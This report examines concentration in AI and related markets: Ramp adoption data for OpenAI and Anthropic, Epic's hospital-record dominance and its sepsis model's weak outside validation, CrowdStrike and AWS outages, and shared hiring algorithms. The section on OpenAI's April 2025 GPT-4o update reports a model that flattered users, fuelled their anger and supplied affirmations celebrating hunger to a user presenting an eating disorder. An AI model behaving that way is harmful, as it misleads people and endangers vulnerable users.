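Similar capability did not immediately produce similar sales. In September 2024, OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than its rivals. The best evidence on what happened next comes from Ramp, which records what businesses pay for. Less than 1% of businesses on Ramp were Anthropic customers in mid-2023, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) reported that the share had reached 14.3% by October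 2025. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April 2026.

| Share of US businesses on Ramp that pay each provider | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% |
| January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| June 2026 report (new method) | 39.5% | 41.0% |
| October 2026 (new method) | 40.6% | 44.8% |

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains that the company changed its method in June, so part of the jump after April is not real growth. Ramp's customers may also differ from American businesses in general. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) adds that the data leave out free tools and AI features inside other software. This probably undercounts Google the most, because many firms get its Gemini model as part of an office subscription.

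Investors in the providers have published other figures, and each investor's survey showed the company it had backed in the lead. Menlo Ventures (2025) reported that OpenAI's share of business usage had fallen from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, while Anthropic's had reached 32%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and surveyed only 150 decision-makers, as TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) notes. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by the venture capital firm a16z, put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56%. The firm has invested in OpenAI and surveyed 100 chief information officers, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Usage and spending are different measures, so both results could be accurate. Both surveys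 also found that OpenAI was losing share to Anthropic, which agrees with the payment data.

Open-weight models have limited what the leaders can charge. Meta's Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4. By September it ranked well above the original GPT-4 but had only about a 43% chance of beating OpenAI's newest model. By 2026 cheap open models were helping to drive down prices across the market, but most spending still went to the strongest closed models. Kharazian found that the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5% of spending in October 2026, slightly more than the month before.

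### Using several providers

Many businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) found that 16% of businesses did so in January 2026, twice the share a year earlier, and that 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. About 4% of each company's customers cancelled every month. By May, according to Ramp, 52% of the firms that used at least one of the two providers used both. Combined with the April shares in the table, this implies that about 23% of all businesses on Ramp were paying both.

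At first, Anthropic grew mostly by adding customers who also kept using OpenAI. Outright switching later became more common, and Ramp reported in May that 43% of Anthropic's customers had moved from another AI vendor. Companies that Menlo surveyed in 2024 most often said they changed models for security and safety (46%), price (44%) and performance (42%), according to figures quoted by Willison (2024). These customers are leaving an early leader for something they consider better, as the lock-in sceptics in the keyboard debate would expect.

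Paying two providers protects a firm less than it might seem to. Ramp suggests that engineers may prefer one model while the sales team uses another. If so, each team still depends on a single provider, and the firm may not be able to move either team's work at short notice. Ramp also suggests that firms may have only been trying out a second provider before settling on one.

Prices have kept falling too. Providers charge businesses by the token, a short piece of text. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the price firms effectively paid per token fell 41% between March and September 2026. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributed falling prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

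Falling prices are good evidence that no provider has locked in the market so far. They are weaker evidence about the future, since the platforms in Korinek and Vipra's comparison also went through costly price competition before their markets tipped. Phillips notes that the cost of renting AI chips rose in 2026 while token prices fell. Anthropic has committed to billions of dollars of computing even though its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If demand fell short, commitments like these could push a provider out of the market, leaving its customers with fewer alternatives. New entrants, however, add alternatives. The share of businesses that pay SpaceXAI, which now develops Grok, rose by 2.2 percentage points in October 2026 to 6.3%.

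### Which loops have evidence behind them

Economies of scale have the strongest evidence, because fixed costs are high and few companies can pay them. So far they have produced a market with a few large providers, not a monopoly. The data and habit loops look weaker across the whole market, and the tipping point in the data flywheel appears only in a theoretical model. In 2023 OpenAI had the most users and the most familiar product, but within three years it had lost first place among the businesses Ramp tracks. User data may still have improved its models, but not by enough to keep it ahead.

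The evidence on integration is harder to interpret because Ramp's payment data don't capture AI built into other software. Customers who get AI this way, without choosing a model separately, may be the most dependent. Memory could plausibly make it harder to switch providers, but Brcic doesn't estimate by how much.

All of this evidence applies more to software companies than to hospitals or law firms. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses supplied 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of them were venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. These firms can compare models easily and have engineers who can replace one with another. A small medical practice that gets AI through its records software has neither advantage, so the turnover at the top of the general market is only weak evidence that doctors could switch as easily.

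## Medicine: AI supplied with Epic's hospital records

Most American hospitals chose an electronic health record (EHR) system before they bought much AI. Staff use this software to write notes, order tests and look up results, so it holds much of the data that a medical AI needs and controls the screens where doctors would read the AI's output. A hospital can simply switch on AI offered by its record vendor, while an outside company has to connect its product first. The largest record vendor is Epic Systems, a private company in Wisconsin. Epic also trains its own models, including one for sepsis that hundreds of hospitals adopted before outside researchers found that it performed poorly.

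### Epic's position in the record market

Epic's share of American acute care hospitals was 43.7% at the end of 2025, up from 42.3% a year earlier, and its share of beds was 56.9%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*. Oracle Health had 21.9% of hospitals and Meditech 14.7%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the hospital shares is about 2,670 even without the smallest vendors, which is well above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market and more than twice the figure for AI models on OpenRouter. The shares come from KLAS Research, which tracks purchases of healthcare software. Its report *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases* calls them only directionally correct because Oracle did not supply a list of its new contracts.

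Epic grew fastest while hospitals were buying their first full record systems. *A problem of Epic proportion* (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic's share of hospital beds rose from 20.6% in 2012 to 46.5% in 2018. The HITECH Act of 2009 had set aside $27 billion to encourage adoption, and hospitals in a hurry favoured a vendor with a record of large installations. Hospital mergers also helped Epic, because merged systems tend to settle on one vendor.

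Few customers leave Epic. It lost only one in 2025, a far lower rate of loss than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Customers stay partly because they are satisfied, as KLAS consistently ranks Epic among the top vendors for customer experience, and partly because leaving is expensive. Abulibdeh and colleagues estimate that leaving Epic would cost a large health system hundreds of millions of dollars to over $1 billion. Moving to Epic can cost as much. Partners HealthCare in Boston budgeted $600 million for its installation and spent $1.2 billion.

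The clearest sign of lock-in comes from customers of Oracle, Epic's main rival. Of those KLAS sampled, 35% said they either might leave or wanted to but couldn't. Oracle still lost a net 56 hospitals in 2025, mostly to Epic.

### Where hospitals get their AI

National survey results published by ONC, the federal office for health information technology, show that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their record system in 2024. They used it, for example, to estimate which patients were likely to deteriorate or be readmitted. The share was 90% among customers of the market-leading vendor, Epic, and 50% among other hospitals.

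Large hospitals and members of hospital chains also use more AI, which explains part of that gap. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) adjusted for such differences using the 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. Epic's customers were still about 20 percentage points more likely than similar hospitals to use predictive AI, and the difference for generative AI was about the same. By then 81% of all hospitals used some kind of AI.

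Hospitals could name more than one source for their AI:

| Source, among hospitals that use each type | Predictive AI, 2024 | Predictive AI, 2025 | Generative AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record vendor | 80% | 74% | 61% |
| Another company | 52% | 68% | 85% |
| The hospital itself | 50% | 55% | 29% |

The drop from 80% to 74% may not be a real decline, since the 2024 figures cover only AI integrated with the record system and the 2025 figures cover all predictive AI. The difference between the two types of AI is more informative. A predictive model needs structured data from the record, such as laboratory results, while a tool that turns a recorded conversation into a note can work largely without them, so outside companies do better where the record matters less. Of the hospitals that used AI to interpret medical images, 73% relied only on sources other than their record vendor, while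 77% of those that used it to draft messages in the patient portal relied only on the record vendor.

Richwine and colleagues also found that Epic's customers mostly used its AI alongside other companies' products rather than in place of them. Among hospitals with generative AI, Epic's customers were 42 percentage points more likely than others to use their record vendor's tools, but just as likely to use an outside company's. This is good evidence that Epic has not shut competitors out. But the survey recorded only whether a hospital used any outside tool, so a hospital that ran one small pilot counted the same as one that relied on outside companies for most of its AI.

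The market for AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the doctor's note, could show whether outside companies can compete with Epic. Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, found that 62.6% of Epic hospitals belonged to health systems that had adopted or were installing an outside company's scribe by June 2025. Three products made up more than 80% of those installations. Epic announced its own scribe in August 2025. If hospitals switch to it when their current contracts end, even though the outside scribes work well, Epic's control of the record system will have mattered more than its competitors' two-year head start.

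### The case for choosing Epic

Many executives favour Epic's products. Redesign Health, a venture capital firm, surveyed 112 leaders of health systems that use Epic, and 71% described their organisations as "Epic-first", according to Fierce Healthcare's *The AI boom could boost Epic's position, health system execs say*. Ease of integration was cited by 74% of all respondents as a reason for their approach to buying. Nearly half said "good enough" capabilities swayed them towards Epic, and about half would buy from another vendor only if it promised a significantly higher return or better results. These systems still spent 43% of the relevant software budget on other vendors' products. The percentages are rough, because Redesign Health funds companies that may compete with Epic and only 8% of its respondents worked at academic-affiliated systems.

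Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, explains in *Damn it, they're good* why Epic's tools appeal to hospitals. They work inside the record from the first day, and buyers are confident that Epic will exist in five years, which no start-up can promise. Choosing Epic also spares a hospital's IT staff from reviewing dozens of sales pitches. Wachter's praise is more persuasive because he advises three companies that may compete with Epic. In Healthcare Innovation's *Survey Highlights Narrowing Window for Competing With Epic*, Kienan O'Brien of Redesign Health said that outside tools had often been better, but not by enough to justify adding another supplier or making clinicians switch between screens.

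The evidence on quality is more mixed. Wachter thinks Epic won largely because it had the best product when hospitals were buying. But Abulibdeh and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of clinicians in Finland agreed that their Epic system had improved care, and they describe troubled installations in Norway, Denmark and Britain. Some of that trouble probably came from switching systems, which is hard with any vendor.

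One AI administrator told Wachter that their health system would pick an Epic tool it graded B over an outside tool it graded A-minus. The Epic tool could do more good in practice, because doctors may ignore an excellent tool that they have to open separately. Although the choice resembles the kind of lock-in that Liebowitz and Margolis doubted was common, in which buyers knowingly pass up something better, it is reasonable if integration is worth more than the difference in grade and the hospital has graded both tools correctly. However, many hospitals did not know how well Epic's sepsis model performed.

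### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic released a model to predict it. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each factor (such as a vital sign, a laboratory result or a medication) by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a risk. The penalty keeps the weights small so that the formula does not fit quirks in the training data. Epic built this version with data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model gave every patient a score from 0 to 100 and updated it every 15 minutes.

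In a study published in 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 adult hospitalisations at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis by clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and by that definition it occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%. They excluded scores that came after a clinician had already acted, because a prediction is of little use once treatment has begun.

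The Michigan team's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the team measured 0.63.

At an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It caught the other 843, so only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and staff would have had to evaluate about eight of them to find one case.

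The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came mostly from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

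Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

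The argument about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than 1,709 cases, and it could not have changed the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger, because they had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. Even so, staff would have had to look at about 38 flagged hospitalisations to find each of them.

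Later studies mostly matched the Michigan results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies of the first version and got an AUC of 0.65. They also reviewed outside tests of Epic's other models. The readmission and end-of-life models scored below the company's figures, but the model for predicting patient deterioration scored 0.79, close to the 0.80 Epic had found.

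In November 2022 Epic released a second version that is trained on each hospital's data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the 2021 study, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). They set the alert threshold at each site so that both versions would catch 60% of cases, then compared the false alarms.

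| | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Version 1, four systems, 2023–25 | Version 2, four systems, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60% | 60% |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 12% | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better at every site, and at three of the four its AUC matched or exceeded Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The 2021 result therefore doesn't show how well the current product works. However, the new figures leave out some difficult cases, because the model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases. All four sites had also tuned the model to their own patients, so the study doesn't show how well it works untuned, and it did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

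### Shared errors across hospitals

The first version of the sepsis model performed better at some hospitals than at others. A study of nine hospitals found AUCs from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This resembles the intermediate case in the earlier example of ten institutions, where the institutions shared only some of their errors.

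When the COVID-19 pandemic began, sepsis alerts from the model jumped across 24 hospitals even though cancelled operations had reduced the number of patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since COVID-19 can cause sepsis. But staff at all these hospitals had more alerts to check just as the pandemic arrived.

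Tuning the second version locally should make hospitals' errors less alike. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a single national threshold would have suited neither. But local tuning also makes a test at one hospital a weaker guide to the version another is running.

### Who tests the models

Epic tested the first version before release, using its own definition of sepsis. Any hospital with the model could have checked it by running it with the scores hidden from staff and comparing those scores with what happened to patients. Outsiders could not easily do this because the model was proprietary. Epic said its customers had "complete transparency", but they still needed statisticians and time to make use of it. Michigan published its findings three years after the model's release. Singh called for more regulatory oversight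 and for open-source models that outsiders could check.

More hospitals now say they test the AI they buy. In ONC's 2024 survey, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, 74% had checked for bias and 79% monitored models after installing them. Fewer had tested all or most of their models, 71% for accuracy (up from 63% a year earlier) and 57% for bias. Another 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital tested for accuracy, although the survey went to the person at each hospital who knew most about its technology.

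These figures don't show how good the tests were, or whether hospitals ran them before relying on the models. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test, and they also have the fewest staff to spot a faulty product in other ways. Customers of the market-leading vendor were more likely to report testing than other hospitals, which counts against a simple claim that a vendor's dominance weakens oversight.

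Sharing a model can even help with oversight, as Hedden and Raghavan argued about discrimination. Michigan's study was relevant to hundreds of hospitals at once, and Epic could fix the design centrally. But the better model did not reach every hospital. In August 2025, nearly three years after it came out, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first, according to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues.

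### Open interfaces and Epic's growth

Interoperability is the usual remedy for this kind of dependence, and the United States has already tried it in medicine. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 banned information blocking, or interfering with the exchange of health records, and vendors can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Federal rules under the Act also require certified record systems to offer standard interfaces based on FHIR, a common format for health data. Yet Epic's share of hospital beds rose from 46.5% in 2018 to 56.9% in 2025.

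Critics conclude that the law was too weak. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that regulators have disclosed little about enforcement and that hospitals can choose whether to join the national exchange framework, TEFCA. They cite research in which hospitals were more than five times as likely to exchange patient data if they had the same vendor. TechTarget's *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment* reports that hospitals choosing Epic often mentioned easier exchange with regional partners. Hospitals would no longer have that reason to choose Epic if records moved equally well between all vendors.

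Two companies also accuse Epic of obstructing competitors. Particle Health alleges that Epic cut off Particle customers' access to data for more than six months, and CureIS alleges that Epic pressed hospitals to replace CureIS products with its own. Epic denies wrongdoing, and both cases were still pending in March 2026.

On the other reading, hospitals can exchange records well enough and choose Epic for different reasons. KLAS found that hospitals also cited the strength of the platform, standardisation and Epic's support. A hospital that could export every record perfectly would still have to retrain thousands of nurses and rebuild its billing procedures, which would make moving very expensive. Epic's defenders add that it supports FHIR and has joined TEFCA, and that its network exchanges more than 20 million records a day.

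Epic's growth figures alone don't show whether the law worked. Epic gained about 26 points of bed share in the six years to 2018 and about 10 in the next seven, but most hospitals already had a record system by then, and nobody knows how much Epic would have grown without the law. Buyers' stated reasons suggest that both sides of the dispute are partly right, since buyers cite data exchange as well as advantages that no interface rule would remove. The American experience is therefore good evidence that a right to exchange records does not, by itself, stop a market from concentrating. The EU has since gone further by requiring vendors to prove interoperability before they sell a record system, though those duties phase in only between 2027 and 2030.

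Interoperability may still work better for AI than for record systems. A hospital can add an outside scribe without replacing Epic, and most Epic hospitals had done so by mid-2025. An outside alternative to a tool like the sepsis model would need timely access to the record and a place on the screen where clinicians already work. Wachter and two colleagues argued in 2026 that the most important policy changes would make this kind of integration easier. Epic had just announced Agent Factory, a platform on which customers can build and monitor AI agents, but Wachter wrote that it was unclear whether the platform would make other companies' tools easier to test and connect.

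## Single-supplier failures: CrowdStrike, AWS and a ChatGPT update

Epic's sepsis model worked better at some hospitals than at others, so its customers shared only some of its errors. Other faults reach most of a supplier's customers within hours. The security company CrowdStrike, after a failure in 2024, and Amazon Web Services, after one in 2025, published detailed accounts of how one fault spread and how long the repair took. Neither failure came from an AI model. OpenAI published the same kind of account for a ChatGPT update that changed how its model behaved.

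### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent Windows computers a file with new attack patterns to look for. Machines that loaded it crashed, restarted and crashed again.

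CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch: patterns of this type had 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. The mismatch had done no harm since February because earlier patterns accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never looked for a value there. When one of the new patterns required a specific value in that field, Falcon tried to read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

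CrowdStrike had tested this type of pattern, but all 12 of its automated test cases also accepted anything in the 21st field. The program that checked each file before release was built on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values, so the faulty file passed. Microsoft's certification programme tests each version of Falcon with the pattern files that exist at the time, so it couldn't catch a file written months later.

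Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike outage affected about 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That percentage understates the disruption, because CrowdStrike sells mainly to organisations, and hospitals and airlines were among those affected.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Withdrawing it protected machines that had not yet loaded it, but many already stuck in a restart loop could not download a correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. By 29 July, the number of Windows machines running Falcon was back to about 99% of its earlier level, a difference within the normal weekly variation.

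Only Windows computers running CrowdStrike's Falcon software crashed, so institutions could fall back on computers with another operating system or another company's security software, provided their essential programs ran on them. A backup site that also ran Falcon on Windows could fail along with the main one.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing from groups of data centres called regions. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, its Northern Virginia region lost contact with DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many of AWS's own services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to a blank DNS entry.

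The blank entry came from a precaution against failure. AWS ran three independent copies of the program that updates these addresses, so that the other two could carry on if one broke down. One copy fell far behind and overwrote the newest list of addresses with an old one. A second copy then deleted the old list as out of date, although it was now in use. The automatic system could not recover, so engineers had to correct the error by hand.

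AWS found the source in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in under three hours, but the whole event lasted about 14 and a half hours. During the failure, the system that manages AWS's physical servers lost its connections to many of them. It had so many to reconnect to that its attempts expired before it could finish, and AWS had no set procedure for this. Further backlogs then built up in the systems that connect new servers to the network and distribute traffic.

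Briefly's *AWS Disruption Exposes Fragility in Critical Cloud Infrastructure* says the failure affected thousands of companies in more than 60 countries, though these figures are rough at best. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among them. In Britain, customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland reported trouble with online banking. All three belong to Lloyds Banking Group, so having accounts at two of them may not have helped. British and European rules on critical suppliers address this kind of shared dependence.

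AWS customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although they lagged behind. Servers that were already running also stayed up. But some customers in other regions could not sign in to AWS's control panel or query their data warehouses, because those functions depended on Northern Virginia.

### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT supplied them.

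The fault began in training. OpenAI improves its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that this and other changes had each looked useful alone but had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

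OpenAI's tests missed the update's sycophancy. None of the evaluations it used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released it, which it later described as the wrong call.

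The user trial had much the same weakness as the new training signal, because both relied on whether people liked the answers and so could reward flattery. CrowdStrike's checking program had failed in a similar way, because it assumed the same 21 values as the file it was checking.

OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt, which fixed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

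Users could have moved to another company's chatbot, but only if they had noticed the change. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. In the OpenAI forum discussion *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user asked for a way to review updates and defer or decline them.

### AI providers' outages in 2026

The most serious AI outage of 2026 was probably on 3 September, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to go down together. The National CIO Review's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages* reports that Downdetector, a site where users report outages, had more than 37,000 complaints about ChatGPT at around 11 a.m. Eastern time.

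Grok's outage was the longest, at three hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Claude had errors for nearly three hours. Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, notes that Anthropic found the cause within 15 minutes but took almost two and a half more hours to deploy a fix. At OpenAI, a routing error kept some users out for about half an hour, and a second period of errors followed, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

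At least two of the failures, Grok's and Claude's, may have had a common cause. They began at about the same time, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). SpaceXAI blamed a fault at its data centre in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners". ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add on* notes that Anthropic rents all the capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's first Memphis data centre. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem for Claude's errors, but neither company confirmed a link. Some users guessed that people who had lost Claude and Grok then overloaded ChatGPT, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

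Google did not confirm a Gemini outage, so firms with a Gemini contract probably had a fallback. Firms that paid both OpenAI and Anthropic may have had access to neither for part of the morning.

OpenAI had a longer outage on 23 July, when some users saw errors over nearly seven hours. OpenAI (2026) attributed it to an infrastructure provider whose routine maintenance had removed network routes in and out of one region. After the first recovery, the provider's automatic defences against cyberattacks cut off traffic again.

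Outages also seem to have become more frequent. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that four major AI apps had 51 days of serious disruption in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Claude accounted for 39 of them, which the analysis attributes to its rapid growth. A day counts as serious disruption when an app draws more than ten times its usual number of complaints, so the figures reflect complaint volume rather than the length of outages.

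### Outages and silent faults

Customers notice an outage at once because the service stops or returns errors. In a silent fault, the product keeps working but its output gets worse. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update to a good outage postmortem, but for "an AI personality bug".

AWS's customer support site was designed to bypass an internal account system if that system stopped responding. During the AWS failure, the system responded with wrong information, so the bypass did not start and the site locked out legitimate customers. Similarly, a fallback that starts only when a service goes down will not protect a hospital from a model that keeps responding but gives bad answers.

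Silent faults usually take longer to find. AWS located its fault in 50 minutes, while OpenAI needed about three days. Even that was quick, because flattery is easy to spot. Michigan published its results on Epic's sepsis model three years after the model's release.

A small change could escape notice. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use the same model for 200 decisions a day, and 5% of the decisions are normally wrong. Each hospital has about 10 errors a day. An update that raised the error rate to 6% would add two more, but the daily count varies by about three through chance (√(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1). A hospital that recorded every error would need about three weeks to be reasonably sure that anything had changed.

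If nobody reacted to the update for 90 days, it would cause 1,000 × 200 × 0.01 × 90 = 180,000 extra errors. A seven-hour outage would interrupt about 58,000 decisions, and staff would know about all of them.

Outages can still do more harm than silent faults. Many of the extra errors in this example might be trivial, while losing a system needed in an emergency could harm a hospital's patients within minutes. Outages can also last a long time, and CrowdStrike's customers took days to recover.

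### Whether one supplier can repair a fault for everyone

The three recoveries only partly support the argument that a dominant supplier can repair a fault for all its customers at once, while a hundred small suppliers would each have to find and fix their own.

| | CrowdStrike | AWS | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find the fault | At most 78 minutes | 50 minutes | About 3 days |
| Time to full recovery | Up to 10 days | About 14.5 hours | About 5 days |
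| Who made the repair | CrowdStrike and its customers | AWS | OpenAI |

The AWS outage best supports those who defend relying on a single supplier, because AWS engineers restored the database for every customer and no customer had to correct a DNS entry. But AWS's size slowed the recovery, since it had too many servers to reconnect at once. CrowdStrike could stop the damage from spreading but could not repair it remotely. Once OpenAI recognised the fault, it could carry out nearly all of the repair centrally, but restoring the old model did not reverse what people had already done on the new one's advice.

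A large supplier could also find silent faults sooner. In the hospital example, a provider that saw all 200,000 daily decisions could detect a rise in errors from 10,000 to 12,000 on the first day, because chance variation is only about 100. It would need to know which decisions were wrong, though. OpenAI had feedback from a vast number of people, but much of it measured whether they liked an answer, and a flattering model can score well on that.

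After the failure, CrowdStrike began releasing pattern files in stages, first to a small group and then more widely if nothing went wrong. If it had sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staged release is less reliable against faults that cause no obvious failure. For example, OpenAI had tried its ChatGPT update on a small group, and the good results helped persuade it to release the update.

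CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when and where they install these files. A cautious hospital or bank can wait until others have tried an update, but waiting can also delay fixes, as with the hospitals that kept the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

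## Hiring: when every firm uses the same algorithm

The CrowdStrike, AWS and OpenAI incidents each involved a fault, but a shared algorithm can also do harm while it works as designed. Researchers have studied this mostly in hiring, where many employers buy screening software from the same few companies. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used algorithms from one supplier, HireVue, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). Critics of this kind of monoculture worry that firms will hire worse people and that every firm will reject the same applicants.

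### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order. Each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates accept any offer.

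Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two firms can each prefer a more accurate algorithm to recruiters, whatever the other firm does, even though their two hires would be worth more in total if both used recruiters. Such an algorithm exists however good the recruiters are, as long as two conditions hold. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, either ranking's first choice is worth more on average than its second choice. The second is that the firm that hires second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

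A small example shows how this happens. Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to a firm. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan used, the probability of a ranking is

*φ*^(−*d*) / *Z*

Here *d* is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, *φ* (phi) is the accuracy of the ranking method, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. If the recruiters' accuracy is 2, each wrong pair halves a ranking's probability, and they put the best candidate first 57% of the time. An algorithm with an accuracy of 2.2 does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

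| | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Adopting it raises the firm's result from 6.21 to 6.41 if the rival uses recruiters, and from 6.14 to 6.19 if the rival uses the algorithm. But when both firms adopt it, each gets 6.19, slightly less than the 6.21 each would get if both used recruiters.

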